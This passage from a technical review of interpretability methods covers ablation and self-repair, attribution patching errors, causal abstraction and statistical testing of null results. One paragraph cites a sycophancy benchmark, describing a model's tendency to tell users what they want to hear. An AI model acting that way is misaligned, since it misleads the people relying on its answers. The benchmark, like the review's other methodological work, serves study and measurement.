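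Ahmad and colleagues instead changed the first component's signal by degrees. They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families) whether statements were true or false. Each statement x had a partner x′ that differed in one detail and had the opposite answer. In each model, one or two "core" neurons accounted for 53% to 57% of the preference for the right answer. If a(x) and a(x′) are a core neuron's activations on the two statements, the experimenters set it to

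a(λ) = m − (λ/2) · Δ, with m = [a(x) + a(x′)] / 2 and Δ = a(x′) − a(x)

They call λ the dose. At λ = 1 the neuron has its normal activation, at λ = −1 it has its partner's, and at λ = 0 its activation is halfway between the two and does not distinguish true from false.

Ordinary ablations also have a dose, but the experimenter does not choose it. Suppose a core neuron has activation 3 on a true statement and 1 on its false partner, so its signal is +1 or −1 relative to the midpoint of 2. Setting the activation to zero makes the signal −2 in both cases instead of removing it. The dose is −2 for the true statement, which reverses the signal and doubles its size, and +2 for the false statement, which doubles the signal in its usual direction.

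At each dose, Ahmad and colleagues measured how much various later components contributed to the right answer. The components were single neurons or other fixed directions in the weights. Within the range from −1 to 1, most followed a straight line:

E(λ) = own + γλ

Here "own" is the part that does not depend on the core neurons, and γ is the response to them. A component with negative γ is a counterweight, and one with positive γ is a relay, which passes the signal on. The counterweight in the example has own = 0 and γ = −1.5. At λ = −1 it would add 1.5, because its contribution always has the opposite sign to the first component's. One counterweight in Gemma changed in a similar way, from −2.1 in the intact model to +3.9, as the experimenters removed and then reversed the core signal.

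Of the 81 components that the core neurons could influence, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. Of those 68, 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. Ahmad and colleagues fitted the lines to doses of 1, 0 and −1, then tested them at ½ and −½. The lines accounted for 65% to 91% of the variation at the test doses, depending on the model.

A backup that takes over gradually could also produce a straight line, though one that switches on suddenly would not. The line E = 1.5 − 1.5λ has the same slope as the counterweight in the example but is zero in the intact model. The definition counts both as counterweights, and some of the tested components were inert in the intact model. But many measurably opposed the right answer before the core neurons were altered, which is better evidence than a straight line that they were already active.

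The study covers one task and one answer position, and the responses level off beyond λ = −1. Ahmad and colleagues also selected components whose output weights favoured or suppressed words such as "true" and "wrong", so 68 of 81 is not an estimate for components in general. However, they found a similar pattern in GPT-2 on a different task, identifying which of two people received something. Seven of the ten attention heads that the intervention could reach followed the law, and all seven were counterweights.

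Rescaling accounted for at most 4.5% of the response in the components checked. This is compatible with Rushing and Nanda's figure of 30%, because giving a neuron its partner's activation does not necessarily shrink the residual stream, whereas removing a head usually does.

### Perturbations of equal size

Ablation can also cause damage that has little to do with what the component computed. Kousar and Zia tested this in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (November 2026), using an image classifier built partly from attention blocks and partly from Mamba blocks, which pass information between image patches in a different way. Replacing a block's output x with its average x̄ amounts to adding the perturbation x̄ − x. For comparison, they added the entries of this perturbation to x in shuffled order. The shuffled perturbation has the same size and enters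 at the same point, but its direction is unrelated to the block's output.

On 50,000 photographs, real and shuffled ablations lowered accuracy by nearly the same amount. Across the 12 blocks of the smallest model, real ablations lowered it by 0.016 percentage points less on average. The 90% confidence interval ran from 0.044 points less to 0.016 points more, well inside the 0.10-point margin that Kousar and Zia had set before the main runs. Only one block individually showed a significant difference.

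The comparison did detect differences in two networks without Mamba blocks, DeiT-Small and Swin-T. Seven of the 12 blocks in DeiT-Small and eight of the 12 in Swin-T differed significantly from their shuffled versions, and real ablations were worse by up to 4.2 and 1.0 points, respectively. But removing a block from MambaVision lowered performance by only 0.34 points on average, compared with 2.1 in DeiT-Small and 1.7 in Swin-T, which limited how large a difference could be. Relative to these drops, the differences in MambaVision were about as large as in Swin-T but much smaller than in DeiT-Small.

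Given this control, the damage from removing a block can't be treated as a measure of how valuable the block's information is. Removing the block that mattered most to accuracy lowered it by 1.13 points, but that block's shuffled perturbation lowered it by 1.29. An ordinary ablation study would have ranked this block as the most important, when the network may simply be fragile at that point.

The control does not show that the block's information is useless, because losing the information and adding noise on top of it might reduce performance equally for different reasons. The control also matches only the size and location of the perturbation. If the network is especially sensitive to changes in certain directions, a real ablation could do more damage than the control just because it changes activations in those directions.

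Removing all six attention blocks together lowered the smallest model's score by 20.6 points, about seven times the sum of the six separate losses. As with the OR gate, removing one block at a time had hidden most of this loss. Perturbations of different blocks may point the same way and add up, so Kousar and Zia preserved this alignment by using the same shuffle for all the blocks in a stage. The shuffled perturbations lowered the score by 7.8 points. Size and alignment explain only part of the loss, and the rest depends on what the blocks compute.

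### What attribution patching misses

Activation patching needs a separate run for every component, and a large model has too many. A prompt of 1,024 tokens produces 2.7 billion neuron activations in a 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla model, according to Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*. *Attribution patching* estimates all the effects from two forward runs and one backward run:

estimated effect = (a′ − a) · ∂L/∂a

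where a is the component's activation, a′ its replacement and L the measure of the output. Researchers usually patch the components with the highest estimates to check them. This exposes overestimates, but a component with an estimate near zero never gets checked.

Kramár and colleagues identified two common causes of such misses. One is saturation, which also affects input gradients. An attention head compares vectors called queries and keys to decide how much weight each token gets. If only one key changes, its token's weight is 1/(1 + e^(−s)), where s is that token's score relative to the others. At s = 8, the weight is 0.9997 and the slope is only 0.0003. If patching lowers s to −2, the weight falls by 0.88, but the gradient estimate is a fall of only 0.003. Their correction calculates the new attention weights exactly and uses the gradient only for the rest of the network. Applying it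 to all queries and keys takes less computation than two forward passes.

The other cause is cancellation. In the counterweight example, removing the first component changes the output by −2 directly and +1.5 indirectly, for a total of −0.5. If the gradient overstates the indirect part by a third, the estimate is −2 + 2 = 0, and the component disappears from the list. Kramár and colleagues repeat the backward calculation once per layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer, and average the absolute values of the resulting estimates. Blocking the counterweight's layer leaves only the direct effect, which has size 2. In Pythia-12B, this method greatly improved the ranks of the worst-missed neurons. Of the three they highlight, two had direct effects 5 and 12 times their total effects, as expected from cancellation. The third had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have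 been among indirect routes.

These corrections bring the estimates closer to the results of activation patching, including its misleading zeros. Removing one input of the OR gate has no effect, so even a perfect approximation would give it a score of zero. To check for missed components, Kramár and colleagues also patch random groups of components and compare the groups that contain a given component with those that don't. This can put an upper limit on the missed effect, provided that the effects of different components roughly add up, which they don't in an OR gate.

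Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, trace most of the error to curvature in the network after the patched component. If δ = a′ − a and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the output measure, then

error = ½ δᵀHδ + a remainder

The correction adds the ½ δᵀHδ term to the estimate and requires one more backward run per component. One GPT-2 head that detects repeated names ranked 7th by activation patching but 27th by attribution patching, and the correction raised its attribution patching rank to 12th.

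The extra term barely helps for the saturated attention weight because the curve is almost flat at s = 8. It raises the predicted fall from 0.003 to 0.02, still far from 0.88. Splitting the change into five steps and applying the correction at each one gives 0.95. Zhang and Wang use such steps for large changes. On Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, five steps cut the error for the five most important heads from 19.8% to 3.5% on a task about names, but only from 53.2% to 48.7% on a task about facts. On a smaller model, the single-step correction more than doubled the error.

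They also divide the size of the correction by the size of the original estimate to flag unreliable scores. In the saturated example this ratio is 5, above their suggested threshold of 0.3, so the score would be flagged even though one step cannot repair it. On one model, the threshold caught 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but only 36% of the flagged estimates were off by that much.

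How well plain attribution patching approximates activation patching depends heavily on the network. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compares the two methods in two models that control robots from camera images and written instructions. The correlation was 0.95 in GR00T N1.7 and 0.09 in π0.5, so validating attribution patching on the first model would not have revealed the poor match in the second.

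A safer approach is to measure some effects exactly in each new setting. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) use such measurements to improve the remaining estimates in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*. On a single prompt, they patch a sample of components and shift all the unmeasured estimates by the sample's median error. For Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, this left 17% to 26% less error than using the same computation to check the largest estimates. But because the shift is the same for every unmeasured component, it cannot identify one whose effect the gradient missed. With many prompts, they can learn a separate correction for each component, because a component's error tends to recur across prompts. On a task about facts, this reduced the error in the components' estimated average effects by 75% to 79%.

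## Do these failures show that attribution misses causal structure?

Some of them do. An attribution map that hardly changes when the network's later layers are randomized misses whatever those layers contribute. Many of the other failures show only that a score predicts the effect of one change but not another, or that several causal accounts fit the same experiments. The answer also depends on whether the question is about the causes of the network's output or the causes of the events it predicts.

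### The network and the world

Suppose a network forecasts storms from a barometer reading. Moving the needle by hand changes the forecast, so a high attribution to the barometer is correct, even though moving the needle does not change the weather. A network trained only to predict can use symptoms as well as causes to reduce its errors, so even a flawless attribution method would not distinguish them. To tell them apart, a scientist would also need assumptions about how the measured quantities affect each other, or an experiment on the quantities themselves. A model can also ignore a real cause, like the drug's dose in the earlier example, so a low attribution does not show that an input isn't a cause.

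The causes of the network's own output are much easier to study. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes a network as a *structural causal model*, which consists of variables, a formula that calculates each variable from its direct causes, and a probability distribution for the inputs. The variables are the network's activations, and the formulas are its layers' operations. An intervention, written do(V = v), replaces the formula for V with the fixed value v and recalculates everything downstream. Ablation and activation patching are both interventions. Because the input distribution is part of the causal model, the same network has a different causal model for film reviews than for arithmetic problems.

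A researcher studying a neural network knows every variable and formula in it and can intervene on any of them, unlike a biologist studying an organism. A list of the network's billions of multiplications is a complete causal model, but it explains almost nothing to a person, so researchers still need a shorter account.

### What each result rules out

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, define faithfulness relative to a model, a set of interventions and a tolerance ξ. For every intervention in the set, the change in output predicted from the scores, Δ̂, must be close to the observed change Δ:

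|Δ − Δ̂| ≤ ξ

They also require that training has prepared the model for the altered inputs or activations. Otherwise, the observed change may only be the model's reaction to something unfamiliar.

The function min(x₁, x₂) from the first section shows how much depends on the choice of interventions. At the input (1, 3), the output is 1. The table compares the actual fall in output with the fall each method predicts. For the gradient, the prediction is the gradient multiplied by the change in input. For every other method, it is the sum of that method's scores.

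| Change | Actual fall | Gradient | Occlusion | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₂ from 3 to 2 | 0 | 0 | no prediction | no prediction |
| x₁ to 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | ½ |
| x₂ to 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | ½ |
| Both to 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Each method correctly predicts the effects of some interventions but not all. The gradient is reliable for changes over which the function is nearly linear, and occlusion is reliable for removing one feature at a time. If the model were linear and the baseline zero, all the predictions would be correct.

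If an attribution map stays the same when the behaviour it describes changes, the method is unsuitable for any task that needs the map to reflect that change, though it may still suit others. As with the randomization tests, passing this test does not establish that the method is faithful.

If ablating a component has no effect, the component was not necessary, given the inputs, the replacement value and the rest of the network. It can still have a causal role, as the OR gate and self-repair in language models showed. An ablation that changes the output does not show that the component performs the function the researcher had in mind, since the shuffled perturbations in MambaVision did similar damage.

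### Two explanations that fit equally well

*The Dead Salmons* treats an explanation as a simplified substitute for the network and asks how well it answers a chosen set of questions, such as what the output would be if a certain activation were fixed at 1. Let q(C) be the correct answer to question q about the network's causal model C, and S_e(q) the answer from explanation e. The average error of the explanation is

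L(e) = E[ D(q(C), S_e(q)) ]

where D measures the distance between two answers and the average E runs over the questions. This makes it possible to distinguish four ways in which an explanation can fail:

- *Estimation error*: the result depends on the sample, the random seed or a missing correction for multiple tests.
- *Misspecification*: even the best explanation of the permitted form fits badly, as when one number per feature has to describe features that work together.
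- *Non-identifiability*: several incompatible explanations fit equally well.
- *Mismatch between measurement and claim*: for example, a probe detects sentiment, and the researcher concludes that the network computes it.

The random-BERT demonstration combined estimation error with a mismatch, and both can be at least partly fixed. Non-identifiability is harder to fix because it remains even with unlimited data of the same kind.

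The paper's minimal example is another OR gate. An input X is 0 or 1, components A and B both copy it, and the output is 1 if either of them is 1. The output therefore always equals X. A *circuit* here is an explanation that keeps some of the components and sets the others to 0. If X is 1 half the time, each circuit disagrees with the network this often:

| Circuit | No intervention | A fixed at 1 | B fixed at 1 | A fixed at 0 | B fixed at 0 |
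|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A only | 0% | 0% | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| B only | 0% | 50% | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| A and B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Neither | 50% | 100% | 100% | 50% | 50% |

Researchers commonly judge a circuit by whether it reproduces the network's normal output, and three of the four circuits do so perfectly. Preferring the smallest circuit leaves a tie between A and B. No other preference for simplicity can break the tie without favouring one of them arbitrarily, because swapping A and B leaves the network the same. Interventions on single components settle the question, because only the circuit with both components predicts all their results correctly.

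Two of these interventions are ordinary ablations with null results. The circuit with A alone predicts that fixing A at 0 will make the output drop to 0 whenever X is 1. The network's output does not change, so the null result refutes that circuit.

In this example, the ambiguity comes from overdetermination. Ambiguity can also come from *underspecification*, where the available evidence fits several explanations even if the network has only one mechanism. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical English-to-Spanish translation model trained on text in which all the doctors are men and no other men appear. One of its neurons makes the translation masculine. The neuron might respond to men, or it might respond to doctors, which would be a bias. Sentences like those in the training data can't distinguish these explanations, but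 a sentence about a male nurse could.

*The Dead Salmons* recommends narrowing the permitted explanations to reduce underspecification. It recommends asking more questions, usually through more targeted interventions, to deal with overdetermination. The male nurse example shows that asking another question can also help with underspecification. In a large network, however, nobody knows in advance which interventions will separate the pathways.

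The causal effect of a fully specified intervention on a network has one correct value, which anyone with access to the network can calculate or estimate. Ambiguity arises when someone also claims that the mechanism is located in the component that had the effect.

### Algorithms that fit random networks

A more ambitious approach, *causal abstraction*, tests whether a network implements a complete algorithm. Researchers use activation patching to replace the part of the activations thought to hold one of the algorithm's variables. If the network implements the algorithm, the output should change as the algorithm predicts. The share of correct predictions is the *interchange intervention accuracy*.

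Because the variable may be spread over many neurons, researchers transform the activations with a reversible function φ, swap some of the transformed coordinates, and transform the result back. They usually train φ so that the swaps have the effects the algorithm predicts.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that this test is uninformative if φ can be any reversible function, because every algorithm for a task then fits every network that performs the task. The proof mainly assumes that no layer loses information about the input and that every layer can still lead to any output. Because the activations still identify the input, a complicated enough φ can encode what the algorithm would do and produce activations that lead to the required output.

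The theorem assumes that the network can do the task, but the experiments also included networks that could not. Sutter and colleagues used sentences such as "Juana and Kristi found a mango. Kristi gave it to", where the right continuation is "Juana". Their algorithm had one intermediate variable, the order in which the names appear. When φ was itself a neural network, the accuracy was 100% for Pythia models with random weights at every size tested, from 31 million to 410 million parameters. The most complex φ also achieved near-perfect accuracy throughout training, although the largest model began to learn the task only at around step 3,000. A linear φ approached that accuracy only once the model was fully trained.

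The accuracy was measured on held-out sentences, so φ had supplied a mechanism that the random networks lacked, rather than merely memorising its training examples. But flexible maps do not always succeed in practice. In another task, one of the algorithms stayed near 50% even with a non-linear φ. Sutter and colleagues suspect that φ was too small, so a low score does not refute an algorithm either.

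Restricting φ to linear functions makes the test informative again, but it adds an assumption about how networks store information. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) likewise links the question of what a network implements to the question of which operations on it count as evidence. According to the paper, no pretrained large language model was known to store a causal variable non-linearly, although small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences do. Linearity is therefore a reasonable working assumption for language models, but the result of the test depends on it.

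### A dispute about permutations

Even in very small networks, a series of successful causal tests can fail to determine the mechanism. Several research groups trained networks with one hidden layer on permutations, or reorderings, of five objects. Given two permutations, the network had to output the one, out of 120, that has the same effect as applying both.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that the networks multiply matrices. A *representation* ρ assigns a matrix to every permutation so that combining permutations corresponds to multiplying their matrices. According to this account, the network looks up the matrices for inputs a and b, multiplies them, and scores each possible answer c by

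tr( ρ(a) ρ(b) ρ(c)⁻¹ )

The trace (tr), the sum of the diagonal entries, is largest for the correct answer. Two representations accounted for 84.8% of the variation in the network's outputs, and removing the rest did not increase the error.

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) studied the same task and architecture in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* but found no evidence of matrix multiplication, except in the trivial case where the "matrix" is a single number. They found neurons whose input from each permutation was almost constant across blocks of permutations called *cosets*. One such neuron helps determine whether a given object ends up in place 5. The first permutation moves the object to an intermediate place and contributes −4, −2, 0, 2 or 4, depending on that place. The second permutation contributes the negative of the number for the place it sends to place 5. The two contributions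 cancel exactly when the places match, so if the neuron is active, the object is not in place 5.

Removing the neurons without this pattern left accuracy unchanged in 126 of 128 networks. Stander and colleagues then tested interventions suggested by their account, and the results agreed with it. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) repeated the interventions on networks that add numbers modulo 53. Because 53 is prime, this task has no useful cosets, so the coset account cannot be true of these networks.

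| Intervention | Accuracy, permutations | Accuracy, addition modulo 53 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Swap the vectors for the two inputs | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse the sign of one input's vectors | 0% | 0% |
| Reverse the sign of both | 100% | 99.69% |
| Replace ReLU with absolute value | 100% | 99.88% |

The results are nearly the same. The last intervention also reduced the error, which Stander and colleagues had considered strong evidence for cosets because the matrix account does not predict it. But the same intervention reduced the error in the addition networks too. These interventions could have refuted the coset account, but their results gave it little support.

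Wu and colleagues found that both accounts were partly right. Each neuron's values come from a single representation, as Chughtai and colleagues had observed, and are also constant on cosets. But neither account had explained how the neurons work together. In the new account, the representation permutes a small set of vectors, and each neuron handles one pair of them. For inputs x and y, the neurons' contributions over all pairs add up to a score for each possible answer z that depends only on x⁻¹zy⁻¹. This product is the identity (the permutation that moves nothing) exactly when z is correct.

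To test this, Wu and colleagues turned the explanation into a proof about each network's accuracy. A program builds an ideal network that follows the explanation exactly, then calculates how far the real network's outputs can differ from the ideal ones. For 45 of 100 networks, the proof guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95%, in about a third of the time needed to try every input. For roughly half of the networks it guaranteed nothing, and many of these did depart from the explanation. The coset account gave no useful guarantee for any network. Wu and colleagues do not treat this as strong evidence against that account, because they had to make choices in translating an informal explanation into a proof.

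Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, use the dispute to argue for a standard way of auditing such claims, since both original papers had passed peer review. A more recent theorem supports part of the combined account. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, proved that in an idealised version of training, each neuron almost surely settles on a single representation (together with its complex conjugate). The neuron's weight matrix within that representation has rank one, as in Wu and colleagues' account. The theorem derives this structure from the training process instead of fitting an explanation to a finished network. However, its networks square their inputs instead of using ReLUs, and they train on every pair of permutations.

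### Can better methods find the mechanism?

Many researchers expect better methods to solve these problems, and some failures have simple remedies, such as a different baseline for Integrated Gradients. *The Dead Salmons* argues that many of the fixes, including random baselines and limits on probe capacity, are statistical remedies that researchers have introduced case by case. Applying them consistently would be better, but they do not resolve non-identifiability.

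Madsen and colleagues change the network instead. They trained Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, to fill in masked words, so a missing word is a familiar input. Before the output, the model passes through a layer of concepts whose contributions add up:

logit = sum of the concepts' contributions + remainder

Deleting a concept's contribution from this sum changes the logit by exactly that amount, so attribution and intervention agree. On average, the model comes within about 10% of the benchmark performance of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute. But the agreement covers only the final sum, not how the earlier layers computed the concepts. The labels may also be incomplete. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a concept labelled "sports" that also carries information about gender.

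On a *realist* view, a network implements a particular algorithm, and the aim is to discover it. The permutation networks give this view some support, because the later account explained what both earlier ones had found. *The Dead Salmons* points out that a realist needs evidence that singles out one algorithm, but it does not reject realism. Overdetermination alone is no objection to realism, because the OR gate's true mechanism consists of both pathways. The mistake is to stop after finding one pathway that is sufficient for the output.

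Others judge explanations by their usefulness. Lee and colleagues cite a model for grading arthritis in knee X-rays that performed significantly better after experts corrected the concepts it had predicted. A tool can be useful without fully explaining the mechanism, but showing that the explanation helped still requires comparing it with something simpler. Such evidence seems scarce. *Explainability Research Must Focus on Foundations rather than Ad hoc Methods* (Srinivas, 2026) reports a survey in which researchers were somewhat optimistic about explanation tools but had no way to quantify the benefits.

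That survey comes from a position paper by Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), *Position: Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, which argues that the field should settle its problem definitions and standards of evaluation before producing more methods. Srinivas adds that most accepted explainability papers at three leading conferences proposed new methods, while very few addressed definitions, evaluation or applications. The criticism fits feature attribution well. The gradient, occlusion and the Shapley value gave different scores for min(x₁, x₂), and nobody can say which are wrong until someone specifies which interventions the scores should predict.

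## How should a null result be tested and reported?

Even when researchers have specified which interventions a score should predict, an experiment may find no agreement between the score and the interventions' effects because it was too small or its measurements were too noisy. To interpret a null result, a reader needs to know which effects the experiment would probably have detected.

### Not significant is not the same as no effect

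A significance test assumes that there is no effect and calculates p, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one. Researchers usually reject the assumption when p is below 0.05 and keep it otherwise, but with a small sample they would often keep it even if the effect were real. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, therefore notes that p = 0.30 does not show that there is no effect.

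The GPT-2 experiment by Xie and Al-Moubayed provides a real case. For the linear probe, the rank correlation between averaged SHAP scores and the direction of steering effects was −0.054 over 116 features, with p = 0.563 after correction for multiple tests. For a correlation r over n features, a standard approximation gives a confidence interval:

z = ½ ln[(1 + r) / (1 − r)], with standard error 1 / √(n − 3)

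Here z is −0.054 and the standard error is 1/√113, or 0.094. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, from −0.238 to 0.130. Converted back to correlations, this is about −0.23 to 0.13. (An adjustment for rank correlations widens it by less than 0.01 at each end. The formula also treats the features as independent, which features of one network may not be, so the true uncertainty could be larger.)

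The result is therefore compatible with a weak positive correlation, no correlation, or a somewhat stronger negative one. If the true correlation were 0.1, an experiment with 116 features would reach p < 0.05 only about 19% of the time. This probability of detecting a real effect is the experiment's *power*. Researchers often aim for 80% power, which requires a true effect of about 2.8 standard errors. With 116 features, this minimum detectable effect is a correlation of about 0.26. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026), a study of language models that grade text, reports the minimum detectable effect for each of its null results.

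Xie and Al-Moubayed also repeated the analysis with ten random draws of 20 features, and no correlation remained significant after correction. They conclude that the results are sensitive to which features are sampled. But with 20 features, even a true correlation of 0.28 would reach p < 0.05 only about 22% of the time before correction, so the sample size alone could explain the lack of significant results.

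### Testing for the absence of an effect

An *equivalence test* starts from the opposite assumption, that the effect is large enough to matter. If ρ is the true correlation and δ the smallest size that matters, the hypotheses are

H₀: |ρ| ≥ δ against H₁: |ρ| < δ

The usual procedure runs two one-sided tests, one against ρ ≤ −δ and the other against ρ ≥ δ. Researchers can claim equivalence only if both reject, so the larger p-value determines the result. *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (2026) states that the test succeeds at the 5% level exactly when the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −δ and δ. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each one-sided test leaves out 5% at one end.

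Suppose δ = 0.1. The 90% interval for the GPT-2 correlation runs from about −0.21 to 0.10, well beyond −0.1. The p-value against ρ ≤ −0.1 is 0.31, so the equivalence test fails. The correlation is not significantly different from zero, but the test doesn't show that it is close to zero either.

In fact, no result from 116 features could have passed this test. The 90% interval extends about 0.15 in each direction, so it would not fit between −0.1 and 0.1 even around an observed correlation of exactly zero. It would take at least 272 features for a perfect zero to pass. To have 80% power if the true correlation is zero, the experiment needs

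n = 3 + [(1.645 + 1.282) / 0.1003]² ≈ 850

where 0.1003 is the bound after the transformation, 1.645 sets the 5% level, and 1.282 allows a 10% chance of missing the bound on each side. A bound of 0.05 would require about 3,400 features.

Only 116 features passed the filters in this experiment. To reach 850, Xie and Al-Moubayed would have had to include features that are active in fewer sentences or come from other layers, which changes the question slightly. A larger sample would give a more precise estimate of how badly the averaged scores predict direction, but it would not fix the problem with averaging, which had made the signs of the scores almost arbitrary.

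The conclusion also depends on δ. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* recommends choosing it on practical grounds before seeing the data. Someone using SHAP to choose features for steering might decide that a correlation below 0.3 is useless. The interval from −0.21 to 0.10 lies well within ±0.3, so the same data support the claim that averaged SHAP scores were a poor guide to direction in this experiment, but not the stronger claim that the scores and the effects are unrelated.

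However, choosing 0.3 after seeing the interval would be cheating. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* instead reports the smallest bound that the data would satisfy, which it calls an *exclusion bound*. For the GPT-2 correlation, this is about 0.21. The paper uses the bound to state which effects the data rule out, not to prove equivalence, and calls a result inconclusive if the bound is too wide to be useful.

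*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) also reports the tightest bound, for the opposite reason. It has more than 11,000 paired trials, so an ordinary test would find effects far too small to matter. With so much data, a significant result says little about importance. The two kinds of test together give four possible readings:

| 95% interval | 90% interval | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| Excludes zero | Extends beyond the bound | There is an effect, which may be large enough to matter |
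| Excludes zero | Inside the bound | There is an effect, but it is too small to matter |
| Includes zero | Inside the bound | Any effect is too small to matter |
| Includes zero | Extends beyond the bound | Inconclusive |

*Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) applies this distinction to a benchmark for sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. For one model answering in its own words, the estimated effect of position was 0.7 percentage points over 196 items, and the test placed it within ±4.5 points (p = 0.04), which the paper calls its one confirmed null. For a compressed version of the model answering multiple-choice questions, the estimate was −7.8 points and the bound ±15.2, and the paper calls the result unresolved. That is the right reading, but the second bound was wider only because there were fewer items, so it reflects the experiment's precision rather than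 the smallest effect that matters.

### Checking that the experiment could have worked

An equivalence test can succeed because the experiment is faulty. If a bug made the program return zero for every intervention, the interval would be very narrow and the effect would appear negligible. A positive control, which is a case with a known effect, guards against this.

Xie and Al-Moubayed tested whether their procedure could detect agreement between attribution scores and the effects of ablating features. They compared the two on sentences edited by adding or deleting a sentiment word. For individual SHAP scores, the correlation was 0.54 after insertions and 0.25 after deletions, so the procedure can detect agreement when there is a clear source of sentiment.

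A positive control shows only that an experiment can detect effects about as large as the control's. Adding "it was wonderful" to a neutral sentence is a much bigger change than slightly changing one feature out of thousands, so an experiment that detects the effect of the added words might still miss the effect of the feature change. A better control would include edits of several sizes, down to one that produces the smallest effect of interest.

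Noise can also shrink a correlation without removing it. A classical formula from psychological testing describes by how much:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the scores × reliability of the effects)

Reliability is the share of the variation in a measurement that is not random error. If it is one half for both the scores and the effects, a true correlation of 0.4 will appear as 0.2. A larger sample only makes the estimate of 0.2 more precise. To get closer to 0.4, experimenters have to reduce the noise in each measurement, for example by averaging each effect over more sentences.

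Xie and Al-Moubayed ran their controls in order of dependency, starting with whether the measurement worked at all. The same principle suggests an order for checking any null result from a comparison between attributions and interventions:

1. Did the model's output change? If not, there was nothing for the scores to predict. Xie and Al-Moubayed chose the strength of their steering on three features with high SHAP scores, where it moved a probe's estimated probability of positive sentiment by about 4 percentage points on average. Other features may have moved the output much less. In an ablation experiment, an unchanged output is the finding itself, so the check is whether the ablation changed the activation.
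2. Could the readout detect the change? In the sentence pairs, GPT-2's preference between "wonderful" and "awful" moved the right way much more often than chance, but in many cases it missed a change in sentiment or pointed the wrong way.
3. Did the attribution and the intervention have the same scope? They should concern the same output, token position, layer and inputs. Steering only the last token corrected the mismatch in position, but the scores still described a probe while the effects described GPT-2.
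4. Was the sample large enough? For a bound of 0.1, 116 features were too few.

If one step fails, the later ones may not matter. Eight hundred features would not have helped if the steering had been too weak to change the output.

### Correcting for many tests

An experiment that tests many features, layers or methods can produce apparent effects by chance, as with the dead salmon. With 20 independent tests and no real effects, the probability of at least one p-value below 0.05 is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The *Bonferroni correction* divides the threshold by the number of tests. The *Benjamini–Hochberg correction*, which Xie and Al-Moubayed used, is less strict and limits the expected share of false discoveries among the results called significant. In its simplest form, it ranks m p-values from smallest to largest and multiplies the k-th one by m/k.

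The linear probe had eight tests. The correlation of 0.26 between SHAP scores and the size of the effects had the fourth-smallest p-value, about 0.0055 before correction and 0.0055 × 8/4 = 0.011 after. The correlation of −0.054 had the largest p-value, 0.563, which the correction left unchanged.

Xie and Al-Moubayed report that four of the eight tests survived. But three of the four kinds of score are identical for a linear probe, so the same two correlations each appear three times. Without the duplicates, two of four results survived. Counting passes and failures can mislead if a study does not also report which tests are distinct.

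Correcting for multiple tests prevents false discoveries but misses more real effects. If an experimenter tests each of 116 features with the Bonferroni correction, an effect must be about 4.4 standard errors in size for 80% power, compared with 2.8 for a single test. A result that loses significance only after correction is therefore even weaker evidence of no effect. Xie and Al-Moubayed describe their main outcome as negative because most associations were not significant after correction, but they acknowledge that the correlations had too little power to rule out modest effects.

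### Comparing a result with random networks

A positive control guards against missing a real effect. Computational nulls guard against the opposite mistake of finding a mechanism in a network that has none. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns the comparison with randomized networks into a formal test. The experimenter chooses a statistic T, such as a probe's accuracy or the correlation between attribution scores and intervention effects. The next step is to run the whole analysis on the trained network and on B randomized ones, and to calculate

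p = (1 + number of randomized networks with T at least as high as the trained one) / (B + 1)

If the trained network were no different from the B random networks, it would be equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all B + 1. The 1 in the numerator counts the trained network itself, so p can't be smaller than 1/(B + 1), which is 0.048 for 20 random networks and 0.0099 for 100. With 20, one random network that matches the trained one raises p to 2/21, or 0.095.

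The test keeps the rate of false positives at or below the chosen level for any number of random networks B, but a small B can make a null result inevitable. Suppose an experimenter tests 12 layers with a Bonferroni correction, so that each layer needs a p-value of at most 0.0042. With 100 random networks, no layer can pass, however large the difference, and the experimenter would need at least 239. As with any significance test, a high p-value does not show that training added nothing. To support that claim, the experimenter would need an interval for the difference between the trained network and the random ones.

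What the test shows also depends on what the experimenter randomizes. Randomizing all the weights tests whether the result requires training at all, and randomizing one block tests what that block contributes. Shuffling the labels tests whether a probe could have fitted arbitrary labels equally well. Randomly rotating the activations preserves everything a linear probe could read but changes which neurons carry it, so it tests whether a finding depends on individual neurons. *The Dead Salmons* also suggests comparing against partially trained networks, and recommends that researchers report which comparison they chose.

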